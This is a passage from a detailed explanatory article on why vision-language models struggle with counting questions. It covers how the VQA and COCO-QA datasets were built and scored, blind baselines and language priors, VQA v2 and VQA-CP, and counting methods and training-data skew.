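# Why vision-language models fail at number questions: counting in VQA, COCO-QA and later tests

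## What is a number question, and how is an answer scored?

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "How many cats are in the image?", and returns an answer, which in most datasets is a single word or number. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field's first years, noted that the task covers many older computer vision problems, since one question may ask what an object is and the next what colour it is or whether the day is sunny. They saw its most immediate use in helping blind people, who could ask about the pictures on a web page. Number questions are those whose expected answer is a number. Most are counting questions, which ask how many things of some kind the image shows.

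Systems have done badly on number questions since researchers built the first large datasets for the task, and three claims about the failure are common. Sorodoc, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) made all three in their review of earlier work in *Pay Attention to Those Sets! Learning Quantification from Images*. They wrote that systems can count only small numbers, up to five or six at best, that systems stop counting correctly when the question concerns an unfamiliar type of object, and that number questions are hard because answering them takes a good combined understanding of language and vision. They drew the first two claims from work on the COCO-QA dataset and the third from work on the VQA dataset, so the meaning of the claims depends on what those datasets contain and how their makers scored an answer.

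### How researchers built VQA and COCO-QA

VQA uses 204,721 photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, most of which show several objects. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to write three questions about each photograph, 614,163 in all. The instructions told the workers to imagine a smart robot that could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and to stump it with a question that any person could answer by looking at the picture. Each worker saw the questions already written about the photograph and had to ask something different. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase, using digits for numbers. Because the workers wrote their counting questions to stump a machine, those questions are not a sample of what people ordinarily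 want to count.

Number questions make up 12.31% of the questions on photographs, and questions that open with "how many" make up 10.28%. The shares differ because the annotation files on the VQA download page label the type of answer (yes/no, number or other) separately from the type of question, which depends on its first few words. A question such as "what time is it?" is therefore labelled a number question even though it doesn't ask for a count, as *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) notes. The answer "2" accounts for 26.04% of number answers. The VQA project released a second version in April 2017, with the same photographs and 1,105,904 questions, and many later experiments use it.

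COCO-QA uses photographs from the same collection. In *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) used a program to generate its questions from COCO's captions. For a number question, the program parses the grammar of a caption, splits compound sentences, finds a number word and writes a "how many" question with that word as the answer. For example, a caption about three buses yielded "How many double deckered busses parked near the green truck?", with "three" as the answer. Kafle and Kanan found that many of the resulting questions had grammatical errors and that some made no sense.

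The method also determines what counts as a correct number. In COCO-QA, it is the number a caption writer chose to mention, and caption writers tend to mention what stands out. Ren and colleagues expected the objects in captions to be easier to detect than those in an earlier dataset of human-written questions, and they wanted a dataset that a system could handle with a rough understanding of the image. COCO-QA should therefore be the easier test of counting.

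It holds 117,684 question-answer pairs, 78,736 for training and 38,948 for testing. Number questions are 7.47% of the training pairs (5,885) and 7.07% of the test pairs (2,755). Before settling on these, Ren and colleagues rejected answers that were too rare or too common. They threw out every answer below a minimum frequency, then went through the remaining pairs one at a time. If the dataset already held *c* pairs with the same answer, the program accepted the next such pair with probability

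$$p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le 100 \\ e^{-(c-100)/200} & \text{if } c > 100 \end{cases}$$

So an answer that already had 300 pairs had a 37% chance of gaining another, and an answer with 700 had a 5% chance. This step cut the share of the most common answer words in the test set from 24.98% to 7.30%. "Two" was still the most common answer in the whole dataset, with 3,116 pairs.

### VQA accuracy

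Each COCO-QA question has one reference answer, and the main score is the plain share of exact matches. VQA has ten answers per question, and people often disagree about a photograph. Agrawal and colleagues therefore gave credit in proportion to agreement. If *n* annotators gave the same answer as the system, the system scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose seven annotators say 4, two say 5 and one says 6. A system scores 1 for answering 4, 2/3 for 5, 1/3 for 6 and 0 for any other answer.

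VQA's *Results Format Overview* describes one more step in the official score. The evaluation code leaves out each annotator in turn, scores the answer against the other nine, and averages the ten results. This makes machine scores comparable with human scores, since an annotator's answer can only be compared with the nine others. In the example, the answer 4 still scores 1. The answer 5 drops to 0.6, because two of the ten rounds leave out one of the two annotators who gave it, and the answer 6 drops to 0.3. An answer given by exactly three annotators scores 0.9, so a full score requires at least four.

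Before comparing answers, the scoring code puts everything in lower case, strips articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits. In a widely available copy of the script, *vqa eval* by aagrawal (2022), the conversion covers only "none" and the words from "zero" to "ten", so a system that answers "eleven" scores zero if the annotators typed "11".

The formula scores answers by how well they agree with people's answers, which is a little different from scoring whether they are right. If five annotators count three birds and five count four, both answers get full marks. Kafle and Kanan objected that the size of the majority doesn't matter once an answer has enough supporters. They found that for more than 13% of VQA's yes/no questions, both "yes" and "no" had more than three supporters. They did not publish a matching figure for number questions.

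### How well people do

By this measure, annotators who could see the photograph scored 83.39% on VQA's number questions, compared with 95.77% on yes/no questions. They scored 86.32% on questions that begin with "how many". In a separate check on 3,000 random questions, agreement on number questions was lower, at 78.46%, so the human figure is uncertain by a few points.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the photographs, where objects hide one another or appear small in the background. Agrawal and colleagues also collected questions about 50,000 clip-art scenes, and people scored 95.04% on the number questions about them. The two scores are not fully comparable because the clip-art questions had more predictable answers, with "2" making up 39.85% of the number answers.

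The average annotator's score of 83.39% is the natural reference point for a machine, but a system that always found the most popular answer would score higher. When Agrawal and colleagues made the questions multiple choice and asked three people, the majority choice scored 86.97% on number questions, while the individuals averaged 84.99%. The best system in the same paper scored 36.53% on the original task.

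### Root mean squared error

VQA accuracy has a blind spot that matters more for counting than for colours or animals. Take a photograph of ten sheep, where all the annotators say 10. The answers 9 and 2 both score zero, although the first is a near miss and the second is useless. To tell them apart, researchers use the root mean squared error (RMSE). Over *N* questions with true counts $c_i$ and predicted counts $\hat{c}_i$, it is

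$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{c}_i - c_i)^2}$$

Lower is better. The answer 9 adds 1 to the sum and the answer 2 adds 64.

Because RMSE squares each error, a few large misses can dominate the score. A system that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and misses the last by 20 has an RMSE of 2, the same as a system that misses all 100 by 2.

The ranking of systems can depend on whether accuracy or RMSE is reported. *Interpretable Counting for Visual Question Answering* (Trott, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three systems on 5,000 counting questions from the second version of VQA. Two of them tied on RMSE, at 2.37, but one had an accuracy of 57.7% and the other 50.2%. The more accurate one made fewer small errors and very slightly more large ones. The third system was more accurate than the weaker of those two, at 52.7%, but had a worse RMSE, at 2.64.

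RMSE also counts a miss by one as the same error whether the true count is 2 or 25. In *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* (2016), Chattopadhyay, Vedantam and colleagues thought this did not match human judgement well and proposed a relative version, which divides each squared error by the true count plus one. A miss by one then contributes 1/3 when the true count is 2 and 1/26 when it is 25. Neither version can score an answer that is not a number, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to drop a handful of questions that the systems had answered with "many", "few" or "lot".

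Papers on current models tend to report several measures. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives four for CountBenchQA, a counting test on real-world images. Before extra training, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, gave the exact count for 42.16% of the questions and came within one for 59.67%, with an RMSE of 2.08. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer one, gave the exact count for 87.98%.

### From a fixed list of answers to written text

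Most early systems did not produce a number in any arithmetical sense. They picked an answer from a list. The best system of Agrawal and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. An image network, VGGNet, turns the photograph into a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Its makers had trained it to name the main object in a picture, and Agrawal and colleagues left its weights as they were.
2. A question network reads the question word by word. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that updates an internal state with each new word, and its final state becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers.
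3. A further layer shrinks the image vector to 1,024 numbers as well. The system then multiplies the two vectors together, entry by entry, so that one vector represents both picture and question.
4. A small classifier takes the combined vector and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 fixed answers, the most frequent ones in the data. The system returns the most probable.

The list contains "yes", "frisbee", "3" and "4", and neither the system's design nor its training indicates that the last two are close in value. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. If the correct answer is "4" and the system gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, whether the remaining 0.9 went to "3" or to "frisbee". Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave this as one reason such systems count poorly.

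Their results give the idea some support. On 1,774 counting questions from VQA, an early classifier of this kind had an RMSE of 2.71, while a model that estimates a quantity for each part of the image and adds them up had 1.81. That gap cannot all come from the loss, because the second model had also trained on COCO's labelled object boxes. In a closer comparison, on counting COCO's 80 object types in images where the object was present, a classifier that treated each count as a separate class had an RMSE of 2.70, and a network that estimated the count directly from the whole image had 2.25.

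A classifier can still learn some of the order of the numbers from its training data. Trott and colleagues found that when their classifier's first choice was below five, its second choice was usually an adjacent number. For larger estimates, the second choice was often far from the first.

The fixed list also prevents the system from giving any number too rare to be on it. The 1,000 answers cover 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data. This limit explains little of the failure on number questions, since accuracy on them rose only from 36.77% to 37.04% when Agrawal and colleagues doubled the list to 2,000 answers. The design lasted for years. *Seeing past words* (2020) used a version of LXMERT, a later vision-and-language network, that still chose among 3,129 answers.

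Meanwhile, Ren and colleagues had built one system that was closer to later designs. It converted the image vector to the size of a word vector and fed it to the question network as if it were the first word of the question. The system still chose its answer from a list.

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) outlines how a current vision-language model works. A visual encoder turns the image into many vectors, a small connecting network adapts them for the language model, and the language model processes them in one stream with the words of the question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image vectors, the question and the text so far (*DEX-AR*, 2026).

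The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model averages these vectors in blocks of sixteen, which leaves 256 for the language model, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merging of neighbouring patches in a design that follows Alibaba's Qwen3.5. These models have hundreds of vectors for a photograph, compared with one in the 2015 system, and a flock of sheep can in principle affect many of them.

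A model that generates free text, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers, can write 17 or 143 as easily as 2. But it is still trained to predict the next token, so "3" and "4" are separate vocabulary entries, and the standard loss doesn't account for the distance between them. The old scoring rules also handle free text poorly. If a model replies "There are four cats" and all ten annotators typed "4", the VQA script compares the whole sentence with the digit and gives the reply zero.

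## How much did seeing the image help?

To find out what the image contributes, researchers compare a system with a blind baseline, which answers from the question alone. Blind baselines can score well because of language priors, regularities between questions and answers that let a system guess without the image. Agrawal and colleagues tried several on VQA. The simplest sorts questions by their first few words and always returns the most common training answer for that type. Another removes the image half of their best system, leaving a two-layer LSTM that processes the question. A third records which common words the question contains and ignores most of the word order (a "bag of words").

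| System | Number questions (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 35.77 | 37.54 |
| Bag of words, question only | 36.70 | 48.09 |
| Bag of words with image | 33.67 | 52.64 |
| Two-layer LSTM, question only | 34.68 | 50.39 |
| Two-layer LSTM with image | 36.77 | 57.75 |

These scores come from the development part of the test set, so the last row differs slightly from the 36.53% in the previous section. Seeing the image raised the LSTM system's overall accuracy by 7.36 points but its accuracy on number questions by only 2.09. On those questions, the best system with the image beat the best one without it by 0.07 points, and a rule that looks up the usual answer came within a point of both.

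Agrawal and colleagues found that adding the image to a bag-of-words system lowered its accuracy on questions beginning with "how many" from 43.78% to 40.33%. The same image vector raised accuracy on "what sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12%, so it held useful information about the scene, but little that the classifier could use to count. The drop may come from overfitting, since 4,096 extra inputs make it easier for a classifier to learn chance patterns in the training data. The LSTM system did gain a little from the image on number questions, so the drop isn't a general rule.

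The bag-of-words system scored 47.52% on "how many" questions when it had a human-written caption instead of the image. The score is from the validation set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a caption helped more with counting than the image vector did.

People gained far more than the models from seeing the image. They scored 25.77% on number questions without it and 83.39% with it. Without it, they scored lower than the models because they had not learned from hundreds of thousands of training answers how often "2" is correct.

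### How guessing "2" beats its own share

The answer "2" makes up 26.04% of VQA's number answers, but the rule that looks up the usual answer scores 35.77%. The first figure is a share of individual answers, while the second is an average over questions under lenient scoring, which gives full marks for matching four of ten annotators and 0.3 for matching one.

Suppose ten annotators answer each of two questions. On the first, four say 2 and six say 3. On the second, one says 2 and nine say 1. "2" makes up 5 of the 20 answers, or 25%, but guessing "2" both times scores 100% on the first question and 30% on the second, an average of 65%. A guess's score is never lower than its share of the answers, and it is higher whenever some but not all annotators gave that answer.

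The mix of questions matters too. When a number question doesn't ask for a count, "2" is often a poor guess, and the rule can return something else. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "2" is the correct answer to 39% of questions that begin with "how many".

### The same comparison on COCO-QA

COCO-QA has one reference answer per question, so always guessing the same answer scores that answer's share of the questions. Always answering "two" gets 36.06% of the number questions right. Ren and colleagues found that an LSTM without the image reached 45.34% and the same kind of network with the image reached 46.10%. An average of three systems that saw the image reached 47.66%.

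With the image, the LSTM correctly answered about 21 more of the 2,755 number questions in the COCO-QA test, a gain of 0.76 points. The sampling error on either score is larger, at about 0.95 points. Across all COCO-QA questions, the image raised the LSTM's accuracy from 36.76% to 53.31%.

Number questions went from the highest-scoring of COCO-QA's four categories for the blind systems to the lowest-scoring for the three-system average, because scores on them hardly rose. On the other three categories, the average scored well above the blind systems, with 61.08% on objects, 51.48% on colours and 50.28% on locations.

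The wording of the question helped more than the image did. The blind LSTM, which saw only the question, scored nine points higher than the constant guess of "two", probably because some kinds of object tend to appear in captions with particular numbers. A system that received the image and was told only that the answer was a number scored 29.26%, which is worse than the constant guess.

Ren and colleagues saw some ability to count in very clean images with a single type of object, but called it fairly weak. On DAQUAR, an older and smaller dataset of indoor scenes, they saw no advantage over the blind systems. The aggregate scores are consistent with this, since a skill that works only on a few such clean images would barely change the average.

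### Pairing each question with two images

Goyal and colleagues responded by building the second version of VQA (VQA v2) so that the same question would have different answers for similar photographs. Making every answer equally common across the dataset would not have been enough, because a system could still learn which answers go with which wordings.

Each worker saw a question, its answer and the 24 photographs closest to the original, measured by the distance between VGGNet image vectors. The worker had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. For 22% of questions, workers found no suitable photograph, and in about 9% of cases the new majority answer matched the old one.

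A blind system, which receives only the question, gives the same answer to both photographs in a pair, so in principle it must get one of them wrong. It can still do fairly well on number questions. If one photograph in each pair shows two dogs and the other shows one or three, always answering "2" is right half the time.

Goyal and colleagues tested MCB, the system that won the 2016 VQA Challenge. When they trained it on the old data, its accuracy on number questions was 34.80% on the old validation set and 31.61% on the new one. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell much more, from 81.20% to 70.40%. Training on new data of about the same size brought number accuracy back to 34.69%, and training on the full new set, about twice as large, raised it to 36.66%.

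### Changing the answers between training and test

Training and test questions in VQA v2 still have similar answers, so a system can score higher on the test by learning the common answers in training. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage with VQA-CP, short for "changing priors".

They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. For example, "what color is the" questions answered "white" form one group, and those answered "black" form another. Each group then went entirely to training or entirely to the test. A system that learns to say "white" whenever a question opens that way will therefore get all or nearly all such test questions wrong. The photographs come from the same collection as before, and nearly all the words in the test questions also appear in training.

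The same researchers trained and tested a range of systems on the original VQA, VQA v2 and the VQA-CP version of VQA v2. All the scores below are for number questions, and those in the first two columns come from validation sets.

| System | VQA (%) | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 31.93 | 26.95 | 11.70 |
| Two-layer LSTM, question only | 33.70 | 30.97 | 11.63 |
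| Two-layer LSTM with image | 33.87 | 34.41 | 11.39 |
| Neural module network | 33.45 | 33.23 | 11.92 |
| Stacked attention network | 33.46 | 34.55 | 11.14 |
| MCB | 34.56 | 37.47 | 11.96 |

The neural module network is assembled from small parts according to the question's grammar, and the stacked attention network weights regions of the image by their relevance to the question. On the original VQA, both scored slightly below the blind LSTM. Adding the image raised the LSTM system's score by 3.44 points on VQA v2, compared with 0.17 on the original. The gain grew mostly because the blind score fell by 2.73 points.

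On VQA-CP, every system scored between 11% and 12% on number questions. The rule that looks up the usual answer should score zero, and it scored 11.70% only because annotators disagree and the scoring gives partial credit. The systems that saw the image did no better. MCB scored 40.57% on questions that were neither yes/no nor number, down from 51.76% on VQA v2, so the change of answers lowered its accuracy on number questions far more than on naming objects and colours.

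Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also designed a system, GVQA, that could not easily rely on priors. One part lists what it detects in the image, without access to the opening words of the question. Another uses the question to predict the type of answer needed, such as a colour or a number. On VQA-CP v2, GVQA's yes/no accuracy was 57.99%, compared with 38.35% for the stacked attention network, but its number accuracy was only 13.68%, compared with 11.14%.

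Later papers reported better number scores on VQA-CP, but those scores are poor evidence of counting. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that answers common in VQA-CP's training set are rare in its test set, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the image. It looks up how often each answer occurred in training for questions with the same opening words, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to that count. If "1" occurred 900 times and "2" occurred 100 times, it answers "2" nine times in ten.

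This program scored 49.30% on the number questions, more than any trained system in the comparison, the best published of which reached 31.12%. On questions held out from the training set, where the answers follow the training pattern, the program scored 11.12%.

Teney and colleagues also found that many published methods had used the test set to choose their settings, since VQA-CP has no separate validation set. This could favour methods that gave the reversed answers, even if their designers never intended it. In one of their experiments, penalising a model during training for answering correctly when shown a random image raised its number accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 12.18% to 41.60%, but lowered it on the held-out questions from 49.59% to 34.40%. They advised researchers to exclude yes/no and number questions from their analysis of VQA-CP.

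### Number accuracy in later systems

Number accuracy rose slowly on the original VQA. *From Pixels to Objects* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) compares its own system, which weights both objects and visual features by their relevance to the question, with methods from 2015 to 2017. The system scored 40.91% on number questions and 65.92% overall, which is 4.1 and 8.2 points above the best 2015 system. On questions that were neither yes/no nor number, the gain was 13.3 points. One earlier method, a single-model version of MCB, scored 35.1% on number questions, which is lower than the score from looking up the usual answer.

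Goyal and colleagues noted that the top four entries in the 2016 VQA Challenge scored within 1.51 points of each other on number questions, compared with 7.03 points on questions that were neither yes/no nor number questions. They suspected that very different designs scored much the same on number questions because of priors.

COCO-QA shows a similar pattern. Overall accuracy rose from about 56% for the best single systems of 2015 to 67.51% for Song and colleagues' system, while number accuracy rose from 46.10% to 50.76%. The highest number accuracy in their comparison was 51.00%, from a 2016 method. Every method whose category scores they listed did worst on number questions. Their own system scored 9 points lower on number questions than on location questions, and 19 points lower than on object questions.

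They suggested that a shortage of training data might be the cause, since COCO-QA has nine times as many object questions as number questions. But COCO-QA has even fewer training questions about locations (4,800) than about numbers (5,885), and every system in the comparison that had category scores did better on locations.

General-purpose systems improved slowly on these questions, but a system designed for counting could answer many of them. Trott and colleagues reported 57.7% for theirs, although their test left out number questions that don't ask for a count.

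### Blind tests of recent models

Current models score much higher on newer counting tests, but high scores, like low ones, need to be checked for how much seeing the image helped. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, examined VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, and found that more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

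To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, they split the test questions into five parts, trained the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and had it answer the fifth without any video. They repeated this until it had answered every question. Its score on questions with numerical answers rose from 24.0 to 46.0. These questions include some about sizes and distances, and the scoring gives credit for near misses, so the figure does not measure counting alone.

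A model can learn the same patterns without training on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on 10,000 questions made from the same templates about other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on seeing the video. After they removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess, the trained model scored 48.7 with the video and 32.0 without it.

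Larger language models were no better than smaller ones at guessing answers on VSI-Bench before they were trained on data that resembles the test. The risk that models will guess well comes from such data, as it did with VQA in 2015.

On other benchmarks, models can answer many questions from general knowledge. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy, on average, without images. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Without images, the 2015 LSTM system kept 94% of its accuracy on VQA number questions. The 2026 averages cover questions of every kind, so they don't show how much of their counting accuracy modern models would keep.

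Carefully chosen questions can make guessing nearly useless. On the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. In the runs without them, it passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, which is what lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers would produce. The tasks are not counting questions, but the results show that a strong current model can depend heavily on visual input, which the 2015 scores on number questions gave little reason to expect.

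### Is it wrong to rely on a prior?

Using priors is reasonable when the image is unclear. If a blurred photograph could show two or three buses, and two is the more common number, a sensible observer answers "two". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues accept this, and hope for systems that fall back on general knowledge, such as that the sky is usually blue, when the visual evidence is weak.

Ren and colleagues tried a simple version of the idea. Let *c* be a possible answer, *o* the object in the question and *x* the image. If *o* and *x* are independent once *c* is known, then

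$$p(c \mid o, x) = \frac{p(o \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(o \mid c')\, p(c' \mid x)}$$

The term $p(c \mid x)$ comes from a network whose only input is the image, and $p(o \mid c)$ comes from how often the object occurs in training questions with that answer. Suppose the network gives "three" a probability of 0.55 and "two" 0.45. If the object occurs in 3% of the questions answered "three" and 6% of those answered "two", the products are 0.0165 and 0.027, so "two" becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 62%. Multiplying by $p(o \mid c)$ raised accuracy on COCO-QA number questions from 29.26% to 37.39%, only 1.33 points above always answering "two".

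A prior of this kind improves the average score without adding any ability to count. Someone who asks how many buses are in a photograph usually wants the count for that photograph, and the prior helps least when that number is unusual. A system that combined a prior with accurate visual recognition would score far higher with the image than without it, as people do. The early systems fell short because the image rarely changed their guess.

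But equal scores don't prove that a system ignored the image. The system might count correctly in some photographs where the blind system guesses wrong, and lose as many points elsewhere because the image misled it.

VQA-CP is a harsh test of how much seeing the image helps. In its training data, certain answers almost never follow certain question openings, and a system that learns this pattern loses marks on the test, so even one with some ability to count could fail. The pairs in VQA v2 are fairer, because a system that can detect the difference between two photographs should get both right, whatever answer it has learned to expect. Goyal and colleagues measured how often HieCoAtt, a 2016 system that weights both image regions and question words, did so. Across all types of question, it got both answers right in 13.5% of pairs after training on the old data and in 17.7% after training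 on the new. Even with the new training data, it gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs.

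## Why are small counts easier than large ones?

The claim that systems can count only up to five or six goes back to a remark about COCO-QA. Ren and colleagues wrote that their systems "can sometimes count up to five or six", but only in very clean images with a single type of object. The systems miscounted when several types were in view. When asked how many chairs were in a room with two, one system answered "four" and another "one". Ren and colleagues published no accuracy figures for individual numbers, so "five or six" describes what they saw in particular images rather than a measured limit.

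Agrawal and colleagues averaged their best system's score separately for each of the 50 most common correct answers in VQA's validation set. The system did well on common sights such as "tennis" and "bathroom", less well on "1", "2" and "3", and particularly badly on "5", "6", "7", "8" and "10".

Breaking accuracy down by count can overstate a system's ability with small numbers. Early systems relied on common answers, and the common numbers are small, so guessing probably explains part of their drop in accuracy on larger counts. But most of today's far more accurate models also do worse on larger counts, and guessing can't explain their scores.

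Larger counts are harder for several reasons. Images of seven objects are rarer in training data than images of two, and the standard loss doesn't account for 7 being close to 8. When there are more objects, they are usually smaller and more likely to overlap, and a low-resolution image may blur them together. Each additional object is also another chance to make a mistake. If a system detects each object with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and makes no other errors, it counts three objects correctly 86% of the time and twenty only 36% of the time.

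### Subitizing and three ways to count

People can see at a glance whether they are looking at two, three or four objects, an ability called subitizing. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) explain in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* that with larger sets, people who have no time to count can only estimate. The spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the number of objects. To get an exact answer, people have to match each object to one number word.

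Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed a counting system around subitizing and compared it with two other approaches.

Counting by detection uses an object detector, Fast R-CNN, to draw boxes around possible objects and give each box a confidence score. The count is the number of boxes that score above a threshold, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues tuned for each object type to minimize counting errors. A detector has to locate every object, which is hard when objects are small or hide one another.

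A network counts at a glance, processing the whole image once and estimating the number of objects directly. It could learn, for example, to judge the number of mugs on a crowded table from the visible handles. But it still has to judge the number from a single view, which people find difficult for large sets.

The third approach divides the image into a grid, usually of three by three cells, estimates the count in each cell and adds up the estimates. Each cell holds few objects, so the system can in effect subitize. Since an object may lie across several cells, the correct count for a cell can be a fraction. If $p$ is a cell and $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are the boxes around all the objects of one type, the cell's correct count is

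$$c_p = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\text{area}(p \cap b_j)}{\text{area}(b_j)}$$

A sheep with 70% of its box in one cell and 30% in the next adds 0.7 to the first cell's count and 0.3 to the second's.

How well this method works depends on the size of the cells, since a large cell may contain a whole flock of sheep and a small one only a sliver of a bus. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs, a three-by-three grid worked best and a seven-by-seven grid was much worse.

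A cell can also be ambiguous on its own. If it shows a person's head and chest, the right count is 1 when the photograph ends at the waist, but 0.5 when the legs are in the cell below. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore built a sequential version that passes information about the cells through LSTM networks in two different orders, so each cell's estimate also depends on the other cells.

The table gives the RMSE of each method on three sets of test images. The first column covers COCO's 80 object types, in images that contain the object. The other two cover Count-QA, a selection of questions from VQA and COCO-QA.

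| Method | COCO objects | Count-QA (VQA) | Count-QA (COCO-QA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 2.39 | – | – |
| Detection | 2.78 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Glance at the whole image | 2.25 | 2.19 | 1.86 |
| Grid, separate cells | 2.08 | 1.94 | 1.47 |
| Grid, sequential | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.34 |
| Average of the last three methods | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Two-layer LSTM with image | – | 2.71 | – |
| MCB | – | 3.25 | – |

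On COCO, always answering 1 gave a lower RMSE than the detector, which shows how many of the counts were small.

At low counts, every method except detection made errors of about the same size. Above five, the detector and the whole-image system became noticeably worse, while the grid methods continued to do well. Processing the grid cells in sequence had the clearest advantage over processing them separately at counts from 11 to 15. The limit of about five therefore applied only to some methods, not to counting in photographs in general.

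All the methods counted too few objects more often than too many. On COCO, they undercounted more often than they got the number right. Errors shrank as objects got larger on PASCAL VOC, but showed no steady trend with object size on COCO.

The grid leaves fewer objects in each cell. It also makes every object take up more of the network's input, because the network processes each cell separately. Either change could help with large counts, so the grid's success doesn't show which difficulty it removed.

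### The Count-QA questions

To apply these methods to questions, Chattopadhyay and colleagues wrote a program that takes the first noun in a "how many" question and finds the closest COCO object type by comparing word vectors. For a broad word such as "animal", it adds the counts for COCO's ten animal types.

They then kept only the questions whose correct answer equalled the number of objects of the matched type in COCO's own labels. This left 1,774 questions from VQA and 513 from COCO-QA. One of them was "How many glasses are filled with alcohol?" The program matched it to "wine glass", and the question was kept because all ten wine glasses in the photograph were full. If two had been empty, it would have been removed. The detector counted 5 glasses, the whole-image system 7, the grid with separate cells 8 and the sequential grid 9.

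The filter separates counting errors from errors in understanding the question, as intended, but it also favours the counting methods over the two general systems in the table. A perfect counter of COCO objects would answer every remaining question correctly, while the general systems had to work out from the wording what to count. The general systems' scores are also less certain, especially MCB's, which varied by 0.94 across random samples of the questions. Even so, the results show that better counting alone can greatly reduce errors on these questions, with very simple language processing.

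### Few large numbers in the training data

Current models train on far larger collections than VQA, but small numbers dominate those too. Testolin and colleagues used a program to search the captions of two widely used collections, Conceptual Captions, with about 3 million images, and LAION-400M, with 400 million. The program found numbers followed by a noun, ignored measurements and model names such as "Porsche 911", and added up the numbers in each caption. In both collections, the frequency of a total followed a power law, falling by a roughly constant factor each time the total doubled. Round numbers such as 20 and 30 were more common than this pattern predicts. Some captions contained numbers that did not match the image.

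This shortage probably affects CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network as their visual encoder. *CountVideoBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which CLIP's predicted counts clustered on a few common values, regardless of which objects were being counted.

Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues tried to correct the weakness in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) by training CLIP on 200,000 extra images whose captions gave the right count. They added a loss that is lower when the model scores the correct caption above the same caption with a wrong number. They also built CountBench, a test set of 540 images from LAION-400M, with 60 for each number from two to ten. Their training clearly improved CLIP's accuracy on this test, where a random guess is right 11% of the time.

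A much smaller replication had little success. *CountCLIP* (2024) reports that one version of CLIP scored 27.5% on CountBench without extra training. Training on 2,000 counting images raised the score to 28.88% at best, or about seven more correct answers, and several variants did worse than the original model. The contrast fits the idea that models need many examples, but the replication also used much smaller batches of images, and the original experiment changed the loss as well as the data.

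The rarity of large sets in training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testolin and colleagues point to earlier research in which small networks developed a rough sense of number from simple shapes, even though large sets were as rare in their training data as in natural images. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the role of rarity more directly by leaving some quantities out of training altogether, using images of Go boards.

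### A loss that ignores the order of numbers

The standard loss treats neighbouring numbers as unrelated answers, which can worsen the effect of having few training examples with large counts. A classifier that trains on an image of seven birds learns little about eight, so it has to learn each rare number mostly from the few images that show that number. A system that estimates a quantity can use images of seven and nine objects to improve its estimates for eight.

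The whole-image system in the table above estimates the count directly. It had a lower RMSE on COCO objects than a classifier did, which supports this account, but it also became worse at counts above five. Changing the loss therefore reduced the errors without removing the problem. Models that write text still learn mainly to predict the next token, but the best of them can now count more than a hundred dots.

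### Accuracy by count in recent models

Testolin and colleagues tested vision-language models on images of one to ten non-overlapping objects against a white background. They made 50 images for each number and each of five kinds of object: apples, people, butterflies, dots and cards with rows of clip art. Every number was equally common, so a model could not score well by answering mostly with small numbers.

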